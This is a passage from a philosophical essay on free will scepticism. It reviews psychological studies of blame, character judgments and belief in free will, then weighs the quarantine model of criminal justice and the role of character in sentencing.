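The students answered on seven-point scales, where 4 meant that the men were equally bad and higher numbers counted against the cat-beater. When they compared the acts, the average was 3.04, so they thought beating the woman was more immoral. When they compared the men's characters, on questions about traits such as sadism and empathy, the average was 4.47, so they thought the cat-beater was the worse man. Individually, 76 per cent of the students showed this pattern. The students also thought that beating a cat was rarer, but this did not explain the result.

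People who see two men side by side may look for a difference between them, so in another experiment each of 273 adults read about only one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100. The results were similar. Participants rated beating the woman as a worse act than beating the cat (80 versus 73), but they rated the cat-beater's character as worse than the woman-beater's (61 versus 51).

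Participants who judged the act rated how immoral, blameworthy and deserving of punishment it was. Those who judged the man rated how sadistic and cruel he was, and how likely he was to have normal human feelings. A hard incompatibilist would group the questions in nearly the same way, but would move "immoral" to the second group if she thinks acts can still be wrong. So people can think one man crueller than another while thinking that what he did deserves less punishment. But the differences were modest, and participants rated both men badly on both scales. The experiment didn't require anyone to judge a man cruel but not at all blameworthy, as hard incompatibilists must whenever they call someone cruel.

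Eric Luis Uhlmann, one of the three researchers, has defended a "person-centred" approach to moral judgment, on which people often want to know whether someone is good or bad more than whether an act was right. Uhlmann and Zhu give a more striking example than the cat, in which people may think morality requires sacrificing one life to save many and still take willingness to do it as a sign of bad character. Haji's Dr Deadly case showed that an act can be malicious without being wrong, and ordinary people seem to accept something similar. Landy and Uhlmann (2018), in *Morality is Personal*, call the results behind this approach highly replicable, though Uhlmann is not a disinterested judge of them.

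Tannenbaum and colleagues also studied a decision that didn't involve punishment, asking 81 adults to choose between two candidates for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million a year and a signing bonus worth $40,000. When the bonus was cash, people preferred the cheaper candidate. When it was a marble table, they preferred the more expensive one, whether or not the table had the cheaper man's portrait carved on it. They were willing to spend almost a million dollars a year of the company's money to avoid him, apparently because they thought the table revealed what he was like. A sceptic could make the same choice, since declining to trust a man does not require thinking that he deserves to lose the job.

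However, the researchers think that people use such information for more than deciding whom to trust. Like Hume, they think blame responds to what an act reveals about character. If they are right, the sceptic's position is harder to maintain than it seemed, because one of the usual causes of blame is present each time Ruth notices that Colin is selfish.

### The questions that lead to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe the questions that people work through on the way to blaming someone, and call this the path model. Suppose Ruth comes back to find her wardrobe in pieces on the pavement. She has noticed that something bad has happened, and she then asks:

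1. **Did somebody cause it?** If the wind blew the wardrobe over, she may be angry or upset, but she has nobody to blame.
2. **Did he do it on purpose?** Suppose a boy from next door knocked it over. What she asks next depends on whether he meant to.
3. **If he meant to, why did he do it?** She will blame him very little if he was freeing a trapped child, and a great deal if he did it for fun.
4. **If he did not mean to, should he have prevented it, and could he have?** She will blame him if he was running about where she had asked him not to, but not if he fainted.

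Judging that something is bad requires almost none of this. Ruth can see at once that a smashed wardrobe is bad. To call an act wrong, people usually consider whether it was intentional, but they need not have much else to say. Malle and colleagues point out that someone can call a thing wrong and admit that he cannot say why, but it would be strange to insist that a man deserves blame and give no reason. They cite a participant in an earlier study who had a moral objection to sex between men but did not blame the men for it. They also cite a study in which fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary people's definitions of blame mentioned wrongness. This gives sceptics some support against Morris, who thinks that calling an act wrong already includes blaming the person.

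Malle and colleagues mention judgments of character only as a possible further type of moral judgment. But such judgments must rely on some of the same information as blame. Whether the boy pushed the wardrobe on purpose, and why, bears on whether he is spiteful as well as on whether to blame him. Whether he could have prevented an accident matters directly to blame, but it matters to a judgment of his character only because an accident he could easily have prevented may show that he is careless.

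Ruth can work through the list without asking whether the boy chose to become spiteful or whether determinism is true, even if she accepts everything Pereboom says. Malle and colleagues write that a blamer must be able to explain why the person deserves blame, but they mean an explanation of what he caused, what he intended and what he could have prevented. If they are right about how people blame one another, telling them that nobody has free will should make little difference.

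### Wanting somebody to be free

Some psychologists think that people often reason in the opposite direction, concluding that someone acted freely because they want to punish him. The main defender of this view is the psychologist Cory Clark (not the Clark who reviewed Waller's books).

Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, reported five studies in support of the idea that wanting to punish wrongdoing strengthens people's belief in free will. People expressed a stronger belief in free will after reading about an immoral action than after reading about a neutral one. Students also expressed a stronger belief after hearing about a made-up case of cheating in their own class. Belief in free will was also stronger in countries with more crime, though countries differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence.

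Monroe and Ysidron (2019) tried to replicate the experiments three times, with mixed results. Like Clark and colleagues, they found that participants attributed more free will to a person who behaved immorally than to one who did something neutral. But reading about immoral behaviour did not strengthen participants' belief in free will in general. Monroe and Ysidron suggested another explanation: people see more free will in any departure from a norm, whether it is good, bad or merely strange. For example, people can infer that a man who wears a wedding dress to the supermarket really wanted to, without wishing to punish him.

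*Motivated free will belief* (Clark, Winegard and Shariff, 2019) answered with 14 new studies of 4,014 people, and the effect persisted in eight studies that tested the rival explanation. The published version, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), also pooled the available results. Across 22 studies with 7,619 people, the effect on how much free will people attribute to a particular wrongdoer was equivalent to a correlation of 0.25. The effect on belief in free will generally, across 27 studies with 8,100 people, was equivalent to 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in that belief. Clark and her colleagues concede that the evidence is not decisive.

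The rival explanation may still be partly right. In Clark, Luguri and colleagues' *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?*, people also saw more free will in good acts than in neutral ones, and a wish to punish can't explain that. The researchers think punitive feeling is the main influence only when the act is bad. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) add in *Forget the Folk* that people are more willing to call free will compatible with determinism when they want to preserve moral responsibility.

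Sceptics can use these findings to explain why so many people believe in free will, but not to show that the belief is false. People who want to punish thieves might also be good at noticing that thieves act freely. If anger at a wrongdoer strengthens the belief that he was free, sceptics are also least likely to persuade people when their arguments might do the most good.

### Arguments against free will and the wish to punish

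Many sceptics about free will hope that people who give up the belief will also stop wanting revenge. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, found some support for this in a survey of 244 Americans. People with a stronger belief in free will were more in favour of punishing criminals because they deserve it (a standardised coefficient of 0.24), but no more in favour of punishing them for the good it does (−0.02). The coefficient for deserved punishment fell to 0.16 after controlling for age, education, religion and politics. Conservative social views predicted support for deserved punishment about twice as well as belief in free will did.

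To test whether the belief affects the wish to punish, the researchers wrote a story in which only desert could justify prison. A man had beaten someone to death. He would receive a two-year treatment that was almost certain to stop him offending again, and both sides in court agreed that holding him any longer would deter nobody else. Anyone who still wanted to lock him up was, much like the judge in the afterlife, left with desert as the only reason to punish.

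In one experiment, students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick before recommending a prison sentence. Half read a passage that rejected free will, and half read one on another subject. The first group recommended roughly five years in prison after the treatment, and the second roughly ten. In another experiment, some students read articles about brain science that never mentioned free will, while others read about nuclear power and headache remedies. Those who had read about the brain chose shorter sentences and thought the offender less to blame. The researchers also tested students at the beginning and end of a ten-week course in either neuroscience or geography.

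Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found no such effect in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, despite using larger samples. Some participants rewrote 15 statements against free will in their own words, then learned that one online worker had stolen 80 cents from another. They could say how much they blamed the thief, or take away some of his pay. Other participants, on a public beach in Rhode Island, read one of six short arguments against free will before judging a wrongdoer in a story.

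The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Experiment | People | Effect on punishment or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Shariff and colleagues: Crick's passage | 46 | Sentences shorter by 0.82 |
| Shariff and colleagues: articles on the brain | 88 | Sentences shorter by 0.45; blame lower by 0.52 |
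| Shariff and colleagues: ten-week course | 68 | Sentences shorter by 0.44 after neuroscience, but the change was not significantly greater than after geography |
| Monroe and colleagues: rewritten statements | 352 for blame, 365 for punishment | No significant effect (0.06 for blame, 0.13 for punishment) |
| Monroe and colleagues: arguments on the beach | 275 | No significant effect on blame |

The largest effect comes from the smallest experiment, which is a reason to distrust it. In *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. In the nine experiments that measured punishment, the arguments reduced it by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from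 a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers publish their successes but not their failures. After a correction for this, the estimate was zero, although the correction is unreliable with only nine experiments.

The same meta-analysis weakens a common objection to scepticism about free will. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people cheat more after reading arguments against free will, and some philosophers fear that losing this belief would damage morality generally. But Genschow and colleagues, who include Schooler, found no significant effect across eight experiments on cheating, and the corrected estimate was again zero. So there is little good evidence that these arguments make people more lenient or make them behave worse.

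But these experiments tested people who believed in free will and had just been given something to read. After rewriting the 15 statements, Monroe's participants still rated their agreement with "I have free will" at 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 83 in the control group. Genschow and colleagues found that the effect on belief was weaker at the end of a session than immediately after the reading. Someone who has come to agree with Pereboom after years of thinking about Plum may react quite differently to a thief. Shariff's survey comes closer to testing such people, but we can't tell from it whether their scepticism made them less retributive or the other way round.

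### The urge to strike back

Waller offered an explanation of why arguments might make so little difference to the wish to punish. In his book *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*, he asks why people are so much more committed to moral responsibility than the arguments for it warrant, according to Lake's introduction, of the same title, to a symposium on the book. Waller named several causes, including a deep-rooted belief that the world is just. He thought the most basic was a "strike-back" emotion that people share with rats and chimpanzees. When something hurts us, or we see someone hurt, we want to hit back. This desire feels righteous, and Waller thought people take that feeling as evidence that the culprit deserves to be hurt.

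If Waller was right, people may go on wanting to punish after they lose the belief in free will that seemed to justify it. Shariff and colleagues mention a study by Frank Krueger and others that fits this. In it, people with a stronger belief in free will were more punitive, but only towards offences that did not arouse strong emotion.

The strike-back emotion cannot be the whole explanation, because people, unlike a rat that bites whatever is nearest, are selective about whom they punish. In another of Monroe's experiments, 191 students watched a video in which a woman took $10 from her partner in a game. Some saw her choose to take it, while others learned that a die roll had decided it. Her partner lost the same amount either way, but the students blamed and punished her far more when she had chosen. Whether she had chosen accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in blame. Half the students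 had rewritten arguments against free will beforehand, but this had no significant effect. Waller could reply that the students were calm spectators who had lost no money, and that the woman's partner might have been less selective.

John Lemos, a libertarian about free will who took part in the symposium, draws the opposite conclusion from the emotion. He thinks the emotion is distinct from the belief in moral responsibility, and that the belief may even restrain it. Someone who wants to hit back, but believes that only the guilty deserve it, has a reason to leave the innocent alone. This is plausible, but sceptics can restrain themselves too, since they also have reasons not to hurt people who have done nothing.

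Waller was glad to feel anger at acts of cruelty, but he did not think it justified any particular treatment of the person who committed them. Caruso, in his contribution to Lake's symposium, takes Nichols's distinction between immediate and slower responses and applies it to public policy. He expects arguments about desert to matter most in decisions that allow time for thought, such as setting a sentence or going to war. Krueger's result gives some support to the idea that strong emotion weakens the effect of such arguments, but it does not show that people become more open to argument as their anger fades.

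### Attackers who had little choice

General arguments may leave blame unchanged, but people blame a particular person less when they learn that something impaired his ability to choose. Monroe and colleagues wrote several versions of a story about an assault, in which the attacker's free will was intact or was weakly, moderately or strongly impaired. Among 282 readers, these differences accounted for about a third of the variation in blame, largely because they affected how much ability to choose readers thought the attacker had. Monroe and colleagues also describe experiments by Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Kevin Reuter, in which people denied that a woman was morally responsible if somebody had manipulated her brain in a way that bypassed her ability to choose. According to Shariff and colleagues, judges have given shorter sentences to an imaginary psychopath when his condition was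 described as having a biological mechanism.

These cases resemble Levy's example of Phineas Gage, but they don't show whether ordinary people agree with him, because Monroe's readers judged the attacker's choice and how much blame he deserved, not whether he was vicious. They may have thought him just as vicious but less to blame, or they may have decided that the assault revealed nothing about him. Smith would expect the second, because she thinks a man who attacks her in a delusion shows no moral fault. The case of the woman who took $10 because of a die roll has the same problem, since the roll is no evidence that she is greedy.

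A better test would use an attacker whose cruelty is plainly his own, such as Plum in the third and fourth of Pereboom's cases, and ask the same people both how cruel he is and how much he deserves to suffer. The questions about the cat-beater could be reused almost unchanged. If people who accepted that Plum's upbringing had determined his decision thought him no less cruel but less deserving of punishment, they would be doing what hard incompatibilists recommend. If both answers changed together, it would be harder to believe that people separate the two judgments in practice.

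So far, the evidence supports only part of what sceptics hope. People have ideas of both bad character and blame, and they don't always think that the person with the worse character did the worse thing, so van Inwagen cannot assume that by "shoddy" they mean "deserving of blame". They are also willing to excuse someone whose choice was impaired. But hard incompatibilists want them to accept that even an ordinary thief, whose choice was not impaired, doesn't deserve blame or punishment, and the arguments in these experiments did not reliably persuade them. A sceptic who calls such a thief dishonest should expect most listeners to conclude that he deserves punishment, unless she says she doesn't mean that.

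## Dealing with crime when nobody deserves to suffer

A state must deal with thieves and murderers whether or not they deserve to suffer. Retributivists think it should punish them because they do deserve it, even if the punishment protects nobody. Hard incompatibilists must reject this, since it relies on the basic desert they deny. Abandoning retribution would be a large change in the United States, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Supreme Court has called it the "primary justification for the death penalty" and the American Law Institute has made desert the dominant principle for sentencing in its Model Penal Code.

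Many people who care little about retribution still believe that the state must never punish an innocent person, or punish a guilty one more than he deserves. Sceptics who give up desert also lose the usual explanation of these limits, because if nobody deserves punishment, a rule against undeserved punishment forbids all of it. So they need another reason for locking people up and another account of the limits on what the state may do to them.

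### Justifications that remain

The best-known alternative is deterrence. Jeremy Bentham thought the state should punish people when this does more good than harm, mainly by making everyone else safer. Caruso, in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, repeats three of Pereboom's objections. Unfairly harsh sentences might deter best. It might be useful to frame somebody if the police could not find the culprit after a series of horrible crimes. And deterrence may severely harm one person, without his consent, for the benefit of others. Some defenders of deterrence reply that framing people would hardly ever be for the best, and that nobody could trust officials to recognise the exceptions. They are probably right, but this protects innocent people only as long as framing them does more harm than good.

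A second approach treats punishment as moral education. Jean Hampton, its best-known defender, thought that punishment should make a wrongdoer reflect on the moral reasons for the law, as a parent's punishment is meant to do for a child. Pereboom doubts that this works on adults, because children are easier to change and most adult criminals already know the moral code they are breaking.

Pereboom and Caruso prefer to start from self-defence. If a man runs at you with a knife, you may push him away without first finding out whether he has free will, and you may do so even if he is deluded. But you may not keep hitting him once he is on the ground. The right to self-defence both justifies force and limits it. They use this right to justify incapacitation, which means preventing someone from offending, usually by confining him.

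### From quarantine to prison

Pereboom's argument compares dangerous criminals with people who carry dangerous diseases. Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Hard incompatibilists hold that criminals do not basically deserve to suffer for their crimes.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible, in any sense, for being infected.
3. The state may sometimes isolate these carriers anyway, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
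4. For the same reason, the state may confine a dangerous criminal who does not deserve it.

The argument does not require crime to be a disease. It requires only that someone can be a danger to others without deserving harm.

In *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, Vilhauer objects that self-defence becomes a weaker reason once an offender is in custody, because he is no longer an immediate threat. But he may be harmless only because he is detained. The objection does succeed against anything the state does to him beyond detaining him, and Caruso agrees. Caruso holds that the state must use the least restrictive measures that will protect people, and must try to rehabilitate those it detains, as it tries to cure those it quarantines. The fact that someone can never be safely released is no reason to make his life more miserable than safety requires.

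Caruso adds a duty of prevention to Pereboom's analogy. Health authorities have to prevent epidemics as well as isolate the sick, and he thinks the criminal justice system should likewise make prevention its main task by acting on causes of crime such as poverty, homelessness, abuse and addiction. He cites estimates that about 20 per cent of American prisoners have a serious mental illness. For every American with a severe mental illness in a psychiatric institution, about three are in jail or prison.

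Suppose Dean, who is 24, has beaten a stranger unconscious outside a pub. It is his third such attack in two years. He was drunk each time, and he thinks all three men asked for it. He grew up in a violent home and has had no settled place to live since he was 17.

A court following Caruso's model would first look for the mildest measure likely to work. If a curfew and a ban on alcohol, enforced with an ankle monitor, would keep Dean from attacking anyone, the state could not restrain him further. Suppose he cuts off the monitor and attacks a fourth man. The state could then detain him, but it would have to offer him treatment for his drinking and some preparation for life outside. It could not put him in a supermax prison. Caruso would immediately end the practice of isolating people in these prisons, where they may spend 23 hours a day alone in a cell of about 80 square feet, sometimes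 for decades.

The court would decide how long to hold Dean by how dangerous he is, not by how serious his attacks were. If he is safe after eight months, he should go home, even if one of his victims has lost an eye, but if he is still very dangerous after eight years, he may have to stay. Meanwhile the state should be finding homes for other 17-year-olds in his position. It would owe them homes even if this had no effect on crime, because Caruso bases his model on social justice and thinks that everyone has a claim to a sufficient level of health, security and respect.

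### Danger in place of desert

Critics of this approach fear that without desert nothing would limit how harshly the state treats offenders. Caruso replies first that belief in desert has not limited it much in practice. In figures from 2013, the United States imprisoned more than 700 people per 100,000, while Norway, Sweden and Finland imprisoned about 70. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, Americans were also the most likely, among people in the rich countries surveyed, to reject the statement that forces outside our control determine success in life. This is weak evidence about belief in desert, because the question was about success, the survey left out the Scandinavian countries, and these societies differ in many other ways. But it counts against the claim that believing in desert is enough to keep punishment moderate.

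Caruso's second reply is that retributivists do not agree on what a crime deserves. Kant thought that a society about to disband should first execute its last murderer, while many retributivists oppose the death penalty altogether. H. L. A. Hart asked whether someone who negligently destroys a city has done worse than someone who deliberately wounds one policeman. Caruso's third reply is that his own model also requires proportion, between the restraint and the danger. This does limit what can be done to offenders, but retributivists want the limit to depend on what the crime deserves.

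| Person | A typical retributivist | The quarantine model |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who ignores a stop sign | A small penalty | A fine |
| A non-violent shoplifter who will never stop | A modest sentence for each theft | Monitoring, not detention |
| Dean | A fixed sentence that fits the attacks | Restrictions, then detention for as long as he is dangerous |
| A murderer who is certain never to offend again | A long sentence | No detention to protect people from him |

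The last row, which will trouble most people, describes the killer in the experiment by Shariff and colleagues. Even students who had just read an argument against free will wanted, on average, to keep him in prison after his treatment. A consistent sceptic has to say that, in the story, this would harm him for no purpose. In real life, freeing treated killers might encourage other people to kill, but then the reason for holding them would be deterrence, not self-defence against them.

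### People who never change

The model can also be harsher than retributivism. In Alexander's example, a man who wants to punch his colleague says he would never be convinced that it was wrong, so the state might never release him. Humbach doubts that this is an objection, since it is not obvious that the state must release dangerous people once they have served the sentence they supposedly deserve. He also quotes Pereboom and Caruso, who would detain mass murderers and serial rapists indefinitely if they remained a threat, but would monitor some others who remained dangerous.

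On their view, Alexander's man would probably stay out of prison. The state only needs him to refrain from punching people, whether or not he agrees that it is wrong, and the prospect of losing his freedom may be enough. Dean's case is harder if his attacks are serious and nobody can confidently predict whether he will attack again. A fixed sentence would at least give him a release date. Caruso says that the burden of justification always lies on those who want to take away someone's liberty, so the state should have to show repeatedly that Dean is still dangerous. But officials know that the public will blame them if they release a man who attacks again, and will never hear about a man they held for too long.

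### People who have done nothing

People can be quarantined even if they have not infected anyone. Lemos has objected that, if the comparison with crime holds, the state may also detain people who seem dangerous but have committed no crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that the model protects the innocent because they are no direct threat to others. This answers the worry about framing harmless people, but it does not protect someone who has never hurt anyone and whom a psychologist considers likely to do so.

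Pereboom and Caruso have replied that the right to liberty counts heavily against detaining such a man, that states would probably misuse the power, and that identifying dangerous people would often require invasive tests. They do not rule out detention in principle. Pereboom imagines someone who has unknowingly taken a drag that makes him virtually certain to murder somebody within a week. There is no antidote, and he is so strong that monitoring would be useless. Detaining him for the week seems permissible, and most believers in desert would probably agree, although he deserves nothing bad. If so, detaining an innocent person is not always wrong, and the objection must be that the model protects him only through the weight of his liberty and the uncertainty of the prediction. The second protection will weaken if predictions become much better.

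Michael Corrado, who also denies that people have the free will that desert requires, thinks the state should correct offenders instead of quarantining them. In *Criminal Quarantine and the Burden of Proof*, he argues that the methods of punishment are morally preferable to those of quarantine. Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, answers that if nobody has such free will, there is no reason to think Corrado's model is better than Pereboom and Caruso's quarantine model. There seems to be at least one reason, which is that the state normally punishes people only after they have broken a law. People can therefore know in advance what would lead to losing their freedom and plan their lives around it, which is valuable to them even if they deserve nothing.

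### Whether a decent prison would still deter

Smilansky (2011), in *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, argues that hard determinists could not put their view into practice. Vilhauer summarises the argument in *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*. A society needs some punishment to keep order, but if offenders do not deserve it, punishing them is a great injustice, and the state owes them heavy compensation. A prison that provided enough compensation, which Smilansky calls "funishment", would be so pleasant that it would tempt people to commit crimes. The state would have to spend more and more on a system that caused the crimes it was supposed to prevent. Smilansky has since called denying free will a dangerous gamble.

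Pereboom and Caruso argue that confining dangerous people deters others as a side effect, because hardly anyone wants to be locked up, however decent the building. They call this free general deterrence. The state does not confine people for this purpose, so it does not need to justify using prisoners to influence others.

The difference between harm as a side effect and harm as an aim matters because it affects whether someone is being used. If Dean moved to an uninhabited island, drinkers in his town would be just as safe as if the state had confined him. Confinement protects them by keeping him away, and they gain nothing from his suffering in prison. Deterrence, however, requires a prisoner whom other people can see or hear about. According to Vilhauer, Pereboom conceded in 2014 that someone harmed in self-defence is used merely as a means, but held that the right to self-defence outweighs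 this. The island example suggests that he was wrong to concede that self-defence uses people in this way.

Vilhauer denies that the deterrence is free. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people were content to stay at home, especially when governments sent them money. If the payments had been very large, young and healthy people might have caught the virus on purpose to get them, so a government would have to keep the payments low enough to prevent this. Since it owes people something for confining them, it needs a moral reason not to pay more, and that reason is deterrence. Vilhauer applies the point to a warden who wants only to detain violent people in comfort and believes he has no right to use them to deter others. If the warden discovers that his prison deters people, and he could make it more comfortable, he has a reason to do so until it stops deterring them.

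The warden would not necessarily get that far. He cannot give Dean his freedom, and most people would give up a good deal of comfort to keep theirs. He also has reasons besides deterrence to stop spending, because money that makes Dean's room more pleasant could pay for his victims' medical care or house a teenager who has committed no crime. Smilansky can reply that the state owes Dean the money as compensation, but the state has other obligations too. Still, a comfortable prison might attract someone who is sleeping in the street. Caruso's social policies are therefore necessary to his model, because the better life is outside, the more decent a prison can be without tempting anyone.

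Sceptics disagree about whether they should also aim at deterrence. Caruso accepts it only as a side effect of containing dangerous people. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime Protection and Compassion*, now defends some limited deliberate deterrence. As Vilhauer describes this view, the state may use people to deter others without their consent as long as it does not treat them too severely. Vilhauer thinks this distorts the right not to be used merely as a means, which Kantians regard as absolute. *Deterrence and Self-Defence* gives a different objection. Someone who is already dangerous may leave us no choice but to contain him, but there are many harmless ways to stop people from turning to crime, so deterrent harm is unlikely to be a last resort. This is a good reason to try the harmless ways first, though it does not show that they would be enough.

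### Whether offenders become patients

Some people object more to the model's tone than to its severity. Herbert Morris argued in the 1960s that wrongdoers have a right to be punished. He thought a state that treats crime as illness will end up changing people against their will, as if they were animals.

Elzein (2025), in *Crime, Public Health, and Inhumane Objectivity*, answers with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a violent criminal, first goes to an ordinary prison, where the guards despise him but the chaplain reasons with him. He then goes to a clean modern clinic, where the staff show him violent films while a drug makes him feel that he is suffocating, until violence makes him ill. Elzein agrees that the clinic dehumanises Alex, but because it destroys his ability to commit himself to behaving better, not because it has stopped blaming him. Elzein calls this ability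 taken responsibility, and it is close to Waller's take-charge responsibility. People can have it without basic desert, as when a child promises to feed the hamster.

Poverty, abuse and lead poisoning weaken the same ability, so Elzein concludes that Caruso's policies would respect people more than present practice does. This is persuasive partly because Elzein is more optimistic than Pereboom and Caruso that people may sometimes have basic desert, so scepticism does not commit Elzein to the conclusion.

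Detention until someone is safe raises a harder problem than housing and clean air, because it pressures him to accept therapy in a way that a fixed sentence does not. Dean could refuse therapy in an ordinary prison and still go home when his sentence ended. Under the quarantine model, refusing might keep him detained for years, so his agreement to therapy would not be entirely free. The state can reduce this pressure by releasing him as soon as he is safe, whether because of therapy or just age, but it cannot remove it altogether.

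### What people can claim as persons

*Free Will Skepticism and Personhood as a Desert Base* (Vilhauer 2009) offers a proposal that could protect Dean more firmly. A desert base, a term Vilhauer takes from Joel Feinberg, is whatever makes it true that someone deserves something. If Dean deserved prison, the base would be his attacks, and sceptics reject desert based on actions. But Vilhauer thinks Dean deserves some things just because he is a person, including respect, equal treatment before the law and not being used merely as a means. He did nothing to earn these claims, so they don't depend on his having free will.

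Smilansky accepts that people deserve a minimum level of well-being simply as persons, but he thinks that when someone falls below it, their actions matter to what they deserve. If a factory pollutes a town's air, the residents deserve compensation because they did nothing to deserve the pollution. Vilhauer replies that this cannot be true of every claim about what people deserve. Everyone deserves to be presumed innocent until a court proves them guilty, and nothing they do could make them deserve to lose that presumption. So when a court denies it to someone, we don't explain the wrong by saying that he did nothing to deserve the denial.

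On Vilhauer's reading, Pereboom thinks that nobody fundamentally deserves anything without free will. Their disagreement may be mostly about the word "deserve", and Vilhauer does not mind if people call these unearned claims entitlements. Pereboom and Caruso already appeal to rights to self-defence and liberty, which people also have without earning them. Both sides therefore face Nelkin's argument that rights require duties, and that duties may require the control that sceptics say nobody has.

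Vilhauer works out what people can claim from a criminal court by adapting John Rawls's idea of choosing a society's rules without knowing one's place in it. In his most recent version, the people choosing assume that they will be among the convicted. He argues that they would still accept some punishment, because they would be worse off if all order collapsed. They would reject execution and choose fines in proportion to wealth for non-violent crimes. They would accept prison for violent crimes, but only with good health care, meaningful work, visits, voluntary therapy and continuous review of whether each prisoner could safely leave. Prison conditions could be unpleasant enough not to tempt people into crime, but no worse. When they choose again, assuming that they have been accused but not convicted, they would insist on proof beyond reasonable doubt.

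Since prisoners would rationally agree to these rules, Vilhauer concludes that the state does not use them merely as means when it deters others. Dean's agreement is hypothetical, and its purpose is to test whether the rules are fair to him. The more serious difficulty is that preventing the collapse of order requires very little detention. Assaults in Dean's town could double without society falling apart, and people who thought only of their own interests as prisoners would have no reason to accept longer detention to prevent that increase. Vilhauer admits that he has not shown the rules to be fair to victims, and that giving weight to victims' interests might justify a stricter system.

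Personhood replaces desert as the basis for some protections. It protects innocent people from being framed, because a state that framed someone would be using him merely as a means. It also guarantees decent treatment more securely than desert did, since a retributivist can say that a murderer has forfeited his life, but nobody can forfeit a claim that depends only on being a person. But because all persons have these claims equally, a court cannot use them to decide whether to hold Dean for eight months or eight years. To decide that, it has to judge how dangerous he is, and so, to some extent, what he is like.

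## What a verdict on character may do in a criminal court

A judge deciding how dangerous Dean is will hear a good deal about his character. If the judge concludes that Dean is callous and holds him longer as a result, the decision may seem to rest on desert. Whether it does depends on how the judge uses the conclusion. The judge might think that callous people deserve longer sentences, or that Dean's callousness makes him more likely to attack someone else. Or the judge might simply want to say in open court what sort of man Dean is.

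American law leaves room for all of these. The legal scholar Benjamin Sendor explains that a defendant's character is not an element of guilt, although it can sometimes serve as evidence of what he did or intended. After conviction, the sentencer can consider his good or bad character in choosing the punishment. Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 3661) puts no limit on the information about a convicted person's "background, character, and conduct" that a court may consider. Congress also told judges to aim at both just punishment and public protection, so one judge can treat a man's cruelty as a reason to give him the punishment he deserves, and another can treat it as a sign that he may be dangerous.

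### Character as a ground of desert

Some theorists think character matters to guilt as well, because it explains why people have excuses. Sendor names George Fletcher, Michael Bayles, Richard Brandt, Robert Nozick and Nicola Lacey among them. Suppose a bank clerk drives a getaway car because the robbers are holding his daughter. On a character theory, he has an excuse because his driving does not show that he is dishonest. A clerk who steals to pay for a holiday does show dishonesty, and on this theory he deserves punishment for it. Bayles drew on Hume, who thought an action reflects on a person only if it comes from something lasting in him. On the rival choice theory, the second clerk is liable because he chose to break the law when he could have obeyed it, whatever he is usually like.

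Character theories have trouble with a clerk who steals once after thirty honest years. If the theft was out of character, they seem to excuse him, which no court would do. If one theft is enough to make him dishonest, they add little to the rule that thieves are guilty. It is also unclear why a state that punishes bad character should wait for a crime. Fletcher accepted that it is artificial to judge a person's character from a single deed, but he thought looking further would invade the suspect's privacy.

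A sceptic about free will can keep these theories' account of excuses. Because the getaway driver acted under a threat to his family, his act is poor evidence of dishonesty and of what he will do when nobody is threatening them. But she has to reject the claim that people deserve punishment for their faults, since she thinks the thief is dishonest through bad luck. She also has to accept that an excuse is sometimes no reason to release someone.

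### Two men and four cases

Martin is a gentle school caretaker who drives his elderly neighbours to the shops. He develops a psychosis, becomes convinced that the man next door is poisoning local children, and attacks him with a hammer to save them. Roy likes hurting people. He has burned two of his lodgers with cigarettes for fun and would happily do it again.

Medication then ends Martin's delusions, and he takes it reliably, horrified by what he did. Roy falls down a flight of stairs and is paralysed from the neck down, but he still laughs about the lodgers.

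| | Dangerous | No longer dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Martin while he is deluded: the state detains him in a hospital | Martin on medication: he goes home, and a nurse checks that he takes it |
| Cruel | Roy before his fall: the state detains him | Roy after his fall: he goes home |

On the quarantine model, the state detains a man only while he is dangerous, whether he is kind like Martin or cruel like Roy. Neither man's character changes when the danger he poses does. If the sceptic were secretly relying on desert, Roy would be treated worse than Martin in the right-hand column, and he isn't.

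Martin's case has a real parallel. In *The Retributive Sentiments*, the American philosopher Erin Kelly (2020) describes Eric Clark, who shot and killed a police officer he took for a space alien. An Arizona court convicted him of first-degree murder and gave him a life sentence, which the US Supreme Court let stand in 2006. Retributivists could object to this too, because a man who thinks he is fighting an alien hardly deserves a murderer's punishment. The sceptic cannot promise that Clark would have got out sooner under her model. If his illness had not responded to treatment, he might have been held for just as long, though in a hospital and with regular reviews.

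Character still matters in the left-hand column. Roy's enjoyment of cruelty is a good reason to expect more cruelty from him, and it affects what might change him. Drugs may end Martin's delusion, but somebody would have to persuade Roy that his lodgers matter, or at least that hurting them is not worth the trouble. Vice does not reliably predict danger, however. A callous man may never hit anyone because he values his liberty, and someone warm-hearted may hit people whenever he drinks. So a court has to ask directly what the person is likely to do and how much harm it would cause.

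This changes how a court would use a criminal record. *The Limits of Blame*, a review of Kelly's book of the same name, mentions a man who got 25 years to life for stealing three golf clubs because it was his "third strike", a sentence the Supreme Court upheld. A sceptic would want to know what crimes his record suggested he might commit next. If it pointed only to more shoplifting, monitoring would be enough.

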